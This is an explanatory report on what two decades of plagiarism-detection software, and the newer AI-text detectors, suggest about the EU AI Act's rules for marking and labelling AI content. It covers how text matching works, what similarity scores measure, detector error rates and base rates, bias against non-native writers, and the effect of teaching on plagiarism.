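# What plagiarism-detection software teaches about AI content labelling and provenance rules

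## Plagiarism software, AI detectors and content marks: the basic ideas

Plagiarism-detection software compares a document with a large store of other texts and reports the passages that match. Schools, universities and publishers have used it since about 2000. Since 2023 the same market has also sold AI-text detectors, which estimate from style alone whether a machine wrote a text. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, now requires providers (the companies that supply AI systems) to put machine-readable marks of AI origin into what their systems produce. It also requires deployers (the organisations that use the systems professionally) to tell people about certain kinds of AI-made content. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) sets out both duties.

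Plagiarism software, AI detectors and content marks all give someone a technical signal about the origin of some content, and that person has to decide what to do about it. A lecturer who opens a report with a high percentage on it can ignore it, talk to the student or start a misconduct case. An editor who learns that a submitted photograph carries an AI mark has a similar choice but far less practice in making it. The marking rules are four months old, while universities have acted on software reports for more than two decades, which has led to many studies, complaints and court cases. Probably no other field has as much experience of what people do with such signals.

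The word "detection" covers quite different activities, which makes the comparison harder. A 2024 report by NIST, the US standards agency, treats tracking the provenance of content (its recorded origin and editing history) and labelling synthetic content as separate tasks, and it counts watermarking as a form of labelling. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute releases its first synthetic content guidance report* summarises NIST's idea of detection, which includes searching for both recorded provenance and other telltale characteristics. Detection can therefore mean reading a sign that somebody added or guessing from how a text sounds, so it is clearer to sort methods by the kind of evidence they use.

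### Four kinds of evidence

Plagiarism-detection software, more exactly called text-matching software, looks for passages in a document that also appear in its database. If two sentences in a student's essay also appear in an online encyclopedia, the software highlights them, links to the encyclopedia page and counts them towards a similarity score, the percentage of the document that it found in the database. Anyone can compare the essay with the page and see that the words are the same.

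A match shows only that the text overlaps with a stored source. The student may have copied, quoted with a proper reference, or used a stock phrase. For *Plagiarism Detection Tools Offer a False Sense of Accuracy*, reporters at the news site The Markup ran papers by Claudine Gay, the political scientist who resigned as president of Harvard after accusations of plagiarism, through Grammarly's plagiarism checker. For one paper, the checker suggested that the words "The estimated coefficients and standard errors from the" might come from an article about diabetes in Bali. The words did overlap, but this was not evidence of copying. Turnitin, the leading company in this market, tells its users that its percentage is "not a plagiarism score" and that a human must always review it. A low score doesn't show that the work is honest either, because the software can't match a copied source that is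 missing from its store.

An AI-text detector does not identify a source that a lecturer could compare with a student's essay, or that an innocent student could explain. Given the same essay, it might estimate that a machine probably wrote 85 per cent of it. In principle, this estimate can show that the essay is more like the machine-written texts used to train the detector than the human-written ones. It cannot show that a machine wrote the essay, because some people write the way the models do. The University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* warns staff that the reports can wrongly flag text as AI-generated, and asks for subject experts to review every result and treat it as supporting evidence.

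A mark is a machine-readable sign of AI origin that the provider adds on purpose. It can be a watermark, which is part of the content itself, such as a faint pattern in word choice that someone can detect with a secret key. It can also be signed metadata, a cryptographically signed record of how a file was made, attached to that file. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reports that Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, now embeds patterns in the text its newest models write and attaches digital signatures to the media files they generate. If a press officer has Claude draft an announcement, someone with the right tool can later find the pattern in it.

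Such a mark is much better evidence than a guess from style, because it exists only if somebody put it there. Unless it was forged, it shows that the text passed through Claude, but not who wrote it. Anthropic warns that a person's own text may carry the mark after Claude has only proofread, formatted or translated it. The lack of a mark shows very little, because heavy rewriting can make the pattern undetectable, a short text may not contain enough of it, and the text may come from a system whose provider doesn't mark its output.

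A label is a notice that people can see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" under a video. It shows that somebody, perhaps the uploader or the platform, declared the content to be artificial, and it is as reliable as that declaration. Its advantage over a mark is that it informs people directly. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, points out that a provider can fully meet the marking duty while a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. The friend finds out that the image is artificial only if a platform or other software reads the mark and turns it into a notice.

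The four also differ in how people can check them. Someone who doubts a match can look at the source, while someone who doubts a detector's estimate can only run another detector, which may well disagree. Checking a watermark requires the key or a tool built by whoever holds it, normally the provider. Checking a label means asking whoever applied it what they based it on. A watermark is stronger evidence than a match in that it hardly ever appears by accident, as a shared phrase can, but weaker in that the accused can inspect a match without anyone's permission.

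### False positives, false negatives and base rates

A flag is a tool's report that a document is suspect, not a finding of misconduct. A false positive is an innocent document that the tool flags, and a false negative is a copied or AI-written document that it misses. The false positive rate is the share of innocent documents that the tool flags. The base rate is the share of all checked documents that are copied or AI-written, and it does not depend on the tool.

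People often confuse a detector's false positive rate, which is the share of honest essays it flags, with the share of flagged essays that are honest. Suppose a detector flags 1 per cent of honest essays and 80 per cent of AI-written ones, and a university runs it on 1,000 essays. If 100 of the essays are AI-written, the detector flags 80 of those and 9 of the 900 honest ones, so about one flagged essay in ten is honest. If only 10 are AI-written, it flags 8 of those and about 10 of the 990 honest ones, so more than half of the flagged essays are honest, even though the detector's error rates are the same. A lecturer who takes a 1 per cent false positive rate to mean that a flagged student is 99 per cent certain to have cheated is wrong in both cases, and much further off in the second.

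Nobody knows the true base rate of AI writing in student work, and the closest measure is the share of papers that detectors flag. Turnitin flagged 14.8 per cent of the English-language papers it checked between October 2025 and February 2026 as at least 80 per cent AI writing, up from 3.3 per cent between April and August 2023. Turnitin's *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate* (2026) reports that 19.4 per cent of university work in the United States scored above 80 per cent between October 2025 and April 2026, compared with 10.2 per cent in Australia and 9.8 per cent in the United Kingdom. About half of the American university work showed at least some AI writing, according to Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026).

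None of these figures is a base rate, because each includes honest papers that the detector flagged by mistake and leaves out AI-written papers that it missed. The 2023 and 2026 figures also come from different versions of the tool. Still, the rise is steep enough that the real share has almost certainly gone up too, which makes an average flag more believable than it was three years ago. An honest student's chance of a wrong flag, however, depends only on the false positive rate. Turnitin's detector received 33 million submissions from American higher education in those seven months. If 25 million of them were honest and the detector wrongly flagged only one honest paper in a thousand, it would still have flagged 25,000 honest papers. The same arithmetic applies to any tool that scans huge amounts of mostly innocent material, including watermark readers.

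### From 1994 to December 2026

The commercial history starts in a neurobiology course at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1994 John Barrie, a graduate student who worked as a teaching assistant there, built websites on which undergraduates submitted term papers for anonymous review by their classmates. Vie's *Historicizing the Rise of Turnitin.com* recounts that Barrie came to believe that roughly 15 to 30 per cent of the 123 students had plagiarised in some form, and that some were taking papers from the course website and handing them in to other classes. Barrie's answer was deterrence, through a database so large that students would expect to get caught. By 1996 Barrie had co-founded a company, iParadigms, which opened Plagiarism.org in April 1999 at $20 for up to thirty papers. Turnitin.com followed in January 2000, under a name that Barrie thought less likely to put students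 off. (Turnitin itself dates its start to 1998.)

The service added every paper it checked to its comparison database, so papers from one customer's students were used to check papers from the next customer's. The database held over 220 million papers when Vie wrote, and by early 2024 the company was advertising more than 1.8 billion.

During the 2000s the checks became routine for many lecturers and for the editors of some academic journals. Katherine Pickering Antonova, a historian who got access to two such tools on becoming a professor in 2008, told The Markup that the first run suggested most of the class had copied parts of their essays. Pickering Antonova soon concluded that the software was "just flagging matching text" and eventually stopped using it. At the City University of New York, as at many American colleges, assignments are scanned by default when students hand them in. Adoption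 was never complete, and by 2006 Princeton, Harvard, Yale and Stanford had all decided against Turnitin.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Turnitin launched its AI-text detector in April 2023. Lecturers saw the detector's estimates in the same product that had been showing them text matches for years. They were used to percentages they could trace to a source, and the new percentage had no source behind it, which partly explains the trouble that followed.

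The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts apply from different dates. A voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (the Code) appeared on 10 June 2026, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) (the Guidelines) followed on 20 July. Article 50 of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave providers whose systems were already on the market by then until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. That grace period has now expired, as Jarovsky (2026) noted on the day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

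Turnitin is still the most important company to follow because of its size. Its *Media kit* lists more than 71 million students at over 16,000 institutions in more than 185 countries. These are the company's own figures, and its method of counting may have changed, since an older announcement gave over 20,000 institutions but only 50 million students. Some British customers are leaving. According to the University of Southampton's *Turnitin* notice to staff, the company intends to change its licence so that it can train AI services on student submissions, and the university is moving away from the product. University College London will phase out Turnitin's Feedback Studio as a submission and marking tool during the current academic year, also over the proposed licence changes, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026). Both disputes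 are about who may use students' writing rather than the tool's accuracy.

### What the record can and cannot be asked

Four questions about these tools also matter for the rules on marking AI content. How often did the tools lead to accusations against innocent people, and who were those people? How easily did people evade the tools, and how did the sellers respond? What did the sellers gain from the way they described their products, and did anyone check the descriptions? What happened between a flag and a penalty, and could the accused see the evidence and answer it? A label on AI content can likewise be wrong, a mark can go missing, a provider has reasons to mark well or badly, and a person whose genuine photograph is labelled "AI-generated" will want somewhere to complain.

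The answers do not carry over directly, mainly because mistakes have different consequences. A student whose essay a tool flags may fail the assignment or face a harsher penalty. The Markup reports that teachers frequently use similarity reports to justify a zero, mostly at less selective institutions where staff are overstretched. A person whose post carries an AI label usually faces no penalty. The fines in the marking rules apply to companies that fail to mark content, and Jarovsky gives the maximum as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An error rate that would be indefensible in a misconduct hearing might therefore be acceptable for an AI label.

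That comparison has exceptions. Axios reports that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, has stopped promoting AI-generated video in its main feed, so someone whose video is wrongly classified as AI-generated could lose an audience there. Marks can also end up in settings where the stakes are higher. A watermark that Anthropic adds to comply with a transparency law is still there when a student hands the text in, and a university with access to a tool that reads it could treat it as proof of cheating. A student who wrote every sentence and asked Claude only to correct the spelling could then face the same hearing as one who wrote nothing.

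## How text-matching software works and what a similarity score measures

A similarity report highlights passages, links each one to a place where the same words appear, and gives a percentage. Finding the passages is a search problem that computer scientists had largely solved by 2003. The percentage is simple arithmetic on the search results, and it causes most of the trouble with these tools.

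### From an essay to a list of matches

Besides student papers, Turnitin's database holds about 99 billion web pages and 89 million journal articles, according to Young's *The new Turnitin Similarity Report*, an article on the company's website. Comparing an essay with each of these word by word would take far too long, so this kind of software compares short codes computed from the text instead. Turnitin does not publish the details of its program, but a well-documented public method is winnowing. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken (2003) developed it in *Winnowing* and used it in MOSS, a service that mainly checks programming assignments for copying.

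The program first removes differences that don't matter, such as spaces, punctuation and capital letters. Schleimer and colleagues give the example of a line from a pop song, "A do run run run, a do run run", which becomes "adorunrunrunadorunrun". The program then cuts this string into overlapping sequences of a fixed length, k. With k = 5, the 21 letters produce 17 sequences, starting with "adoru", "dorun" and "orunr".

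Next, a formula called a hash function turns each sequence of letters into a number. Identical sequences always get the same number, and different sequences almost never do if the range of possible numbers is large enough. Two documents that share a number therefore almost certainly share a passage.

Keeping all these numbers would make the index much bigger than the documents themselves, so the program keeps only some of them as the document's fingerprints. Keeping every tenth number fails because one extra letter at the start of a document shifts all the positions. Some earlier systems kept every number divisible by, say, 50. This keeps about one number in 50 on average but leaves gaps. Schleimer and colleagues tried it on 500,000 web pages and found a stretch of almost 30,000 characters without a single fingerprint, so a passage copied from that stretch would not have produced a match.

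Winnowing moves a window of w neighbouring numbers along the sequence one number at a time and keeps the smallest number in each window as a fingerprint. In the song example, with made-up hash values and w = 4, the first window contains 77, 74, 42 and 17, so the program keeps 17. The next contains 74, 42, 17 and 98, and the smallest is the same 17, so the program adds nothing. The fourteen windows in the example produce only five fingerprints.

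The choice depends only on the numbers inside the window, so the program picks the same fingerprint wherever the same passage appears. A shared run of at least w + k − 1 characters always leaves a common fingerprint, and a run shorter than k never does. For the web pages, k was 50 and w was 100, so any shared run of at least 149 characters, roughly thirty words, was certain to match. On random data the method keeps 2/(w + 1) of the numbers, here about 2 per cent. Schleimer and colleagues proved that no method that chooses from the window alone can keep less than 1.5/(w + 1).

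The program then works like a search engine, using an index that lists the documents and positions in which each fingerprint occurs. It looks up the new essay's fingerprints, sorts the hits by source, and joins hits that are neighbours in both the essay and the source into one longer match. A teacher can also submit the assignment handout so that the program ignores any text that came from it.

Schleimer and colleagues write that nobody had reported a false positive in years of running MOSS. By that they mean two different passages that happened to get the same number. If two students honestly quote the same paragraph of Darwin, the match is correct.

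Young describes a similar process for Turnitin. The software discounts common words such as "and", breaks the paper into phrases, gives each phrase an ID and compares it with seven trillion possible matches. It then applies language processing and "strict matching" to limit false positives. Young doesn't say how long a phrase is, how the software decides which phrases to keep or how the last filter works. Without these details, a lecturer can check a match by reading the source but can't recalculate the score.

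### What the percentage counts

The software calculates the score by dividing the amount of matching text by the length of the document. Suppose a student writes a 1,000-word essay with 120 words of properly cited quotation and 60 words of references that also appear in other people's bibliographies. The software finds 180 matching words and reports 18 per cent. Another student's 1,000-word essay contains 60 words copied from a website without credit, and it scores only 6 per cent.

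Turnitin can exclude quotations and bibliographies, which would reduce the first essay's score to about zero and leave the second's at 6 per cent. Young notes that this setting is off by default and often overlooked. The exclusion also works only if the software recognises the quotation. Dee and Jacob (2010), in *Rational Ignorance in Education*, ran 1,259 student papers through Turnitin with most quotations and bibliographies excluded, and many of the highest scores still came from innocent text. Some students had indented long quotations instead of using quotation marks, some had formatted their bibliographies oddly, and some papers contained a lot of common phrases.

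The length of the document matters too. Forty copied words in a 10,000-word thesis come to 0.4 per cent, which Turnitin rounds to zero.

Stapleton (2012), in *Gauging the effectiveness of anti-plagiarism software*, describes two students on one course in Hong Kong. The institute expelled one for repeated plagiarism, partly because a report showed 38 per cent matching text. The other scored even higher, because the assignment was to analyse a text and the student had pasted several paragraphs of it into the essay without quotation marks. Stapleton noticed this only on a closer reading.

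### Why no cut-off works

Dee and Jacob did not trust the scores, so they had several reviewers read the papers. The reviewers found plagiarism in about half of the papers that scored 15 or more, about a third of those between 11 and 15, and 16 per cent of those between 8 and 10. A university that punished every student who scored 15 or more would have punished about as many innocent students as guilty ones and missed the guilty ones who scored lower. If it had lowered the threshold to 8, about five in six of the papers added from the 8-to-10 band would have been innocent. Raising the threshold would not have solved the problem either, since innocent papers were common among the highest scores.

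These proportions come from one highly selective American institution where plagiarism was rare. They would differ elsewhere because the share of high-scoring papers that contain plagiarism depends on how common plagiarism is, the type of assignment and the software's settings. This is another reason why a cut-off chosen in one context isn't reliable in others.

The score also combines deliberate copying, careless citation and coincidental matches. Stapleton sorted the matches in two classes by hand. In one class the average score was 12.1 per cent, of which 4.8 points, or about two-fifths, looked like deliberate copying, 3.6 like careless citation, and 3.9 like coincidence or text that the student had partly reworded. In the other class the average was 4.1 per cent, of which only 0.2 points, or about a twentieth, looked deliberate. Stapleton judged intention from the text alone and admits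 that this can't prove it, but the two classes would still be far apart even with a generous margin of error.

A cut-off does work reasonably well for the length of a single match. Schleimer and colleagues found that each type of document has a length at which matches are likely to come from copying, and that coincidences become common slightly below it. Campbell, in *Busting myths*, another Turnitin article, puts the chance that a 16-word match is a coincidence at less than one in a trillion. Some shorter stock phrases are very common, though. Stapleton found 151,000 exact matches on Google for the ten-word phrase "the purpose of this study is to explore whether the". Long matches nearly always have a common source, but that is also true of correctly quoted paragraphs, so somebody has to look at the quotation marks, the reference and the assignment to find out whether the student used the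 source properly.

The score is still useful for deciding what to read first, and a lecturer short of time could sensibly start with the highest scores. Among the students who knew about Turnitin, Stapleton found no serious case of plagiarism at scores of 7 per cent or below. Dee and Jacob found that plagiarism was both less common and less extensive in the lowest band they checked.

### How well the tools find copied text

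Debora Weber-Wulff of the university HTW Berlin began testing these tools in 2004. HTW Berlin's *Tests of Plagiarism Software* lists further tests from 2007, 2008 and 2010, and another followed in 2013. She then designed the method for a larger test by Foltýnek, Dlabolová, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2020), *Testing of support tools for plagiarism detection*. The team asked 63 companies to take part, and 20 agreed. Fifteen tools remained after four were excluded and one was withdrawn.

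The researchers prepared test documents in Czech, English, German, Italian, Latvian, Slovak, Spanish and Turkish. In each language they took a Wikipedia article and a few pages from another public source, copied one third of each text verbatim, replaced words with synonyms in another third and paraphrased the rest by hand. They added translated text, documents assembled from five sources, and an original text that no tool should have matched. They then read every report and gave each tool a score from 0 (it found a sentence or less) to 5 (it found all or almost all of the copying). They did not use the tools' own percentages because they thought these could be misleading.

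Turnitin averaged 2.8 points for plain copying, 2.5 when the researchers had swapped in synonyms, 1.5 for paraphrase and 0.3 for translation. Urkund, a Swedish competitor, did slightly better on all four. For text pasted from Wikipedia the two scored 4.9 and 5.0, so the matching itself works very well. Their averages for plain copying were probably lower because their databases lacked some of the sources. Only one of the fifteen tools found a Czech thesis that was openly available on a university website, and none found a Slovak paper in an open-access journal. Turnitin scored 3.7 in English and 1.2 in Latvian.

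No tool was rated "useful", the top category. Five were "partially useful", including Turnitin and Urkund, and three were unsuited to academic institutions. The tools also flagged text that was not plagiarised, including common phrases and correct quotations, often because they did not recognise German or French quotation marks or indented passages. When a tool held an old copy of a Wikipedia article, one long copied passage could appear as many small matches with other websites, so a careless teacher might mistake a serious case for a trivial one. Only four tools showed the student's text and the source side by side, which is the easiest way for a lecturer or an accused student to compare them.

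The tests took place in 2018 and 2019, and many companies said they had since dealt with some of the problems. The researchers left out documents behind paywalls because Turnitin has special access to publishers' databases, so the results probably understate what Turnitin finds in journal articles. Several of the researchers help organise conferences that receive money from Turnitin, Urkund and two other companies in the test, which together made four of the five best-rated tools. However, the test documents and data are public, and "partially useful" is not a very favourable rating for a sponsor's product.

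### How people read the score

Foltýnek and colleagues advised the companies to drop the single percentage, because institutions misuse it to make decisions. They suggested reporting the number of matching sequences, their average length and the length of the longest one instead.

Katherine Pickering Antonova, a historian who gave up on the tools, told The Markup that students would panic when they saw their papers marked "60 percent plagiarized", and that it felt wrong to put them through that. Some lecturers also treat the score as a measure of plagiarism. Checking dozens of matches against their sources takes hours, and a lecturer without the time can simply grade by the score. David Smith, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told The Markup he was worried that having a number makes it easier to judge many papers at once.

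Turnitin's 2010 manual, which Stapleton quotes, told instructors that the similarity figures were not the company's assessment of whether a paper contained plagiarism. Campbell writes that no threshold score is "good" or "bad". Young also rejects the idea of an ideal score, but acknowledges that many institutions may have set an acceptable threshold anyway. Despite such warnings, misunderstanding has been common. Social Science Space's *Software Is Not the Silver Bullet to Defeat Plagiarism* (2019) describes research across South Africa's public universities, which used Turnitin widely but largely misunderstood its purpose.

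Turnitin itself has also used a cut-off, counting papers with more than 50 per cent matching text to show the effect of its product. Plagiarism Today's *New Turnitin Study on the Impact of Plagiarism Detection in Higher Education* describes these as incidents of likely plagiarism. Fifty per cent is a more defensible cut-off than 15, but it still doesn't measure misconduct. Young mentions that a student who submits several drafts without enrolling in the class can match their own earlier work.

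### Whether the software or the teaching reduced copying

The software can find copying that a teacher would miss. Stapleton marked one of the worst cases in the Hong Kong study without noticing the copying, and discovered it only after running the essays through Turnitin. It is less clear whether knowing about the software deters students from copying.

Plagiarism Today reports Turnitin's own figures, which show that papers with more than half matching text fell by an average of 33.4 per cent over five years at schools that used the service. These are before-and-after figures with no comparison group, and the count also falls when students reword copied passages.

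Stapleton had two classes of 22 students taking the same course, one before and one after the institute introduced Turnitin. The class that didn't know about the software averaged 12.1 per cent, and the other averaged 4.1 per cent. Half of the students in the first class showed no deliberate copying, and two who had copied more than a quarter of their essays account for much of the gap. The rate of careless citation did not differ significantly, which makes sense because fear of getting caught doesn't teach students how to cite. Stapleton did not assign students to the classes at random, and the students who knew about Turnitin could also check and revise a draft before handing it in.

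In *Does the adoption of plagiarism-detection software in higher education reduce plagiarism?*, Youmans (2011) told a random half of the students in two Californian classes that the software would scan their papers. Youmans expected this warning to reduce plagiarism but found no effect. *Use of Turnitin software does not deter cheating, study finds* (Times Higher Education, 2012) reports that 90 students took part, and that four students across this and a second, smaller study clearly broke the rules, all of whom had received the warning. It adds that the students had learned how Turnitin worked and signed a promise not to cheat before the studies began. If that includes the unwarned half, the two groups differed less than the design suggests, and the study may have missed a real effect.

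Two other studies had conflicting results. At a New Zealand university, Walker followed more than 500 students who knew that Turnitin would check two successive assignments. Stapleton reports that almost a third plagiarised in the first one anyway, and that only a third of those stopped after the lecturer wrote to them about it. Dee and Jacob report that in Croatia, the share of medical students' papers with a lot of matching text fell from 66 to 11 per cent after teachers warned them about the software and the penalties. That study compared different year groups, and its design can't separate the effect of the software from that of the threat of punishment. Warnings probably deter some students in some places, but these studies are too small and too different to show how many.

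The evidence for teaching comes from a stronger experiment. Dee and Jacob paired 28 undergraduate courses, mostly by instructor or department, and picked one of each pair at random. Students in the chosen courses had to complete an online tutorial before uploading their papers. It had 18 screens, with examples of right and wrong uses of a source, and a nine-question quiz that explained each answer. The 573 students did not know they were in a study, and the researchers used Turnitin only as a measuring tool.

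Plagiarism was found in 3.3 per cent of papers from the ordinary courses and about 1.3 per cent of papers from the tutorial courses. *Student Plagiarism and Rational Ignorance in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, reports that the rate was about 10 percentage points lower in the tutorial courses among students who scored below 1200 on the SAT, the American college entrance test. In a survey after the course, almost all the tutorial students answered three questions about plagiarism correctly, compared with 87 per cent of the others. The tutorial students did not think they were more likely to get caught, so the tutorial apparently worked by teaching them about plagiarism rather than by making them more afraid of detection.

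If the papers divided about evenly between the two groups, the whole effect amounts to only a dozen or so papers. The count also leaves out copying in papers that scored below 11 and copying from sources Turnitin didn't hold. Even so, random assignment makes this much better evidence than a comparison of two classes, and the tutorial cost almost nothing.

Many teachers now combine the two approaches and let students see their own reports before the final submission. Wright, a teaching consultant at the University of Pittsburgh, recommends explaining the tool to students, teaching them what plagiarism is, and setting a series of assignments instead of a single paper. Young cites a study of 53 students who plagiarised less on an assignment that went through Turnitin than on one that didn't. The students also asked for teaching alongside the software. Stapleton warned that some students who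 test their drafts may just change words until the matches disappear.

### Journals

Publishers screen manuscripts with the same technology. Turnitin's version for researchers and publishers is called iThenticate, and two conference submission systems include a German tool, Docol©c. Honest overlap is common here too, because researchers often expand a conference paper into a journal article and keep much of the wording.

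Matches in published work need the same careful reading as matches in essays. When The Markup ran one of Claudine Gay's papers through Turnitin, the software flagged four of the lines cited in the complaints against her and missed several others. It also flagged the phrase "receive a 10-year stream of tax credits". Some journals evidently don't check for matches at all. Foltýnek and colleagues cite a 2016 study of plagiarism-detection tools that one journal printed twice, in consecutive issues.

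## AI-text detectors: method, errors and false flags

AI-text detectors can work without a store of texts because language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, tend to write more predictably than people do. A model produces one word or word fragment at a time and mostly picks from the most likely continuations.

### From a text to a score

The simplest detectors measure that predictability directly. They run the essay through a language model, which gives each word a probability based on the words before it. If a text has N words with probabilities q1 to qN, its perplexity is

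perplexity = (1 / (q1 × q2 × … × qN))^(1/N)

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. It would be 2 if every word had a probability of one half, and 50 if every word had a probability of one in fifty. Low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. Some detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much sentence length or predictability varies across the text and tends to be higher in human writing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says the popular detector GPTZero relies on both measures.

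Honest writing can be predictable too. A lab report full of standard phrases has low perplexity, and so may an essay by someone with a limited English vocabulary.

Other commercial detectors rely on a trained classifier. Their makers collect human texts, generate matching AI texts, and train a neural network to tell them apart. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, built such detectors and published the details. They had a language model rewrite 3,164 abstracts that the journal PNAS had published before ChatGPT, and trained a small network on the pairs. The network scores each new abstract, and a score above a cut-off marks it as AI-written. They set the cut-off at the score that only 1 per cent of 5,000 other human abstracts exceeded. The builder therefore chooses the false positive rate,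 here 1 per cent, and that rate holds only for texts similar to those used to set the cut-off.

Turnitin's detector is also a trained classifier. According to a white paper by Turnitin (2024), the program scores a window of a few hundred words from 0 (very unlikely to be AI) to 1, moves on by one sentence and repeats. It then gives each sentence a weighted average of the scores of the windows containing it, and labels the sentence as AI if that average exceeds a cut-off. The percentage on the report is the share of sentences labelled as AI, so an essay with 12 such sentences out of 30 scores 40 per cent. Readers can easily mistake this for a 40 per cent chance that the student cheated.

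Turnitin's detector skips lists, references and tables, and it doesn't score English submissions with fewer than 300 words of prose. It shows an asterisk instead of a score from 1 to 19 per cent. In October 2026 Turnitin changed the English model to handle transitions between human and AI writing better. The company sets its cut-offs to keep false positives low and accepts that it will miss some AI writing as a result. It estimates that a document scoring 50 per cent could contain as much as 65 per cent AI writing.

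### Nothing for the accused to inspect

When a plagiarism checker matches an essay to a website, the student can open the website and compare the two. Turnitin's AI report highlights the sentences behind its percentage but doesn't explain why the program labelled them. Turnitin acknowledges that its model combines many learned patterns and that individual predictions "may not always be explainable in simple feature-by-feature terms". Colorado State University's *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool* lists, among its reasons for not making the tool available, that staff and students can't click through to a side-by-side comparison as they can in a similarity report.

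Students don't normally see the AI report, although an instructor can download and share it. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, a memo to instructors at Washington State University, points out that a student therefore can't notice and explain a high score before the instructor sees it.

A paper's score may also change if someone resubmits it after a detector update. Turnitin updated its English detector in February and October 2026, and each paper keeps its old percentage unless it is submitted again. A student who contests a flag in November may therefore be disputing a score that the current detector would not give.

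### Early claims, and what became of them

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an AI-text detector on 31 January 2023. It caught 26 per cent of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human ones, according to *AI Correction* (2023), a Voicebot news article. At those rates, in a class where one essay in ten was AI-written, about three flags in four would have been wrong. OpenAI withdrew the tool as of 20 July because of its low accuracy, according to a note added to its *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023).

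Turnitin launched its detector that April with a much stronger claim. Chechitelli, its chief product officer, put the false positive rate below 1 per cent in *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities* and assured teachers that when the company reported AI writing, "we're very sure there is". Chechitelli also acknowledged a small risk of error and told teachers to use their own judgement.

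Seven weeks after the launch, Turnitin (2023) reported that the detector was giving different results in real use than in laboratory tests. It had run 800,000 papers written before ChatGPT through the detector and found that false positives were more common when the score was below 20 per cent, so it limited the claim to documents above that score. It also raised the minimum length from 150 to 300 words and changed how it handled the first and last few sentences of a document, where generic introductions and conclusions had caused extra false flags.

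The same update gave a "sentence-level false positive rate" of about 4 per cent. Turnitin explained this as four human-written sentences in every hundred that the software highlights, so it is the share of flags that are wrong, not the share of human-written sentences that are flagged. The white paper later gave the actual false positive rate for sentences, 0.33 per cent in wholly human papers. The 4 per cent figure is also a poor guide to the risk for a student who used no AI, because 54 per cent of the wrongly highlighted sentences were directly next to real AI writing.

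By 2024 Turnitin had tested its second model on 719,877 student papers from before 2019. The model wrongly flagged 0.51 per cent of them, or about 3,700 papers, compared with 0.70 per cent for the first model. It caught 91 per cent of 2,970 other documents that were wholly or partly AI-written. In July 2024 the company stopped showing scores below 20 per cent, although teachers had asked in 2023 to keep them. Turnitin's *AI writing detection model* gives the risk of false positives as the reason.

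### Writers with English as a second language

The best-known evidence of bias is a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues at Stanford University. They gave seven detectors 91 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Zhao reports in *Academic Integrity in the AI Era* that the detectors classified almost all of the American essays correctly but misclassified 61.22 per cent of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated. 97.80 per cent of the TOEFL essays were flagged by at least one detector. The researchers attributed this to the low perplexity of non-native writers' text, which tends to have simpler vocabulary and sentence structures.

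The eighth-graders differed from the other group in age and purpose for writing, as well as in first language. Still, the assignment alone would not easily explain so large a gap, and perplexity is a plausible cause.

Newer tools seem to have closed most of the gap for unaided writing. On about 9,000 human texts, Turnitin measured false positive rates of 0.86 per cent for English learners and 0.87 per cent for native speakers. The company ran this test itself, but academics have reached a similar result with another detector. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) applied GPTZero to 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions rounds before anyone could have made much use of ChatGPT, and the researchers found no sign of a higher false positive rate for international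 applicants or people who had taken an English test.

Non-native writers may still be flagged more often, for a different reason. Many have good reason to use AI to translate or polish their own work, and detectors often flag text that AI has polished.

### Independent tests in 2025 and 2026

Independent researchers have tested the main commercial detectors, except Turnitin's, on text that predates ChatGPT and so certainly came from people. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used 1,992 passages from news articles, blogs, novels, reviews and résumés, along with counterparts written by four language models. Epoch AI used 495 passages by 99 bloggers, novelists and scientists. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and Nakajima and Mizuno used 5,000 PNAS abstracts.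 The table shows how the detectors did on these texts and on AI-written ones.

| Test | Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | none | 1–3%, depending on the AI model |
| | GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–3% |
| | Originality.ai | 0.1% | 3–37% |
| Epoch AI | Pangram | none | none with a plain prompt, 10% when the AI imitated an author |
| | GPTZero | none | 1% and 11% |
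| | Originality.ai | 4% | under 1% and 18% |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram | none | 3% of abstracts that AI wrote from the article |
| | GPTZero | none | 16% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Pangram | 0.02% (1 of 5,000) | 6.5–79.8%, depending on the AI model |

The results for human texts are far better than any from 2023, but finding no errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. As a rule of thumb, a detector that makes no mistakes on n texts could still have a true error rate as high as 3/n, which is 0.15 per cent for 1,992 passages and 0.6 per cent for 495. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human and 200 AI texts, but by the same rule, the true error rate for each type of text could still be as high as 1.5 per cent.

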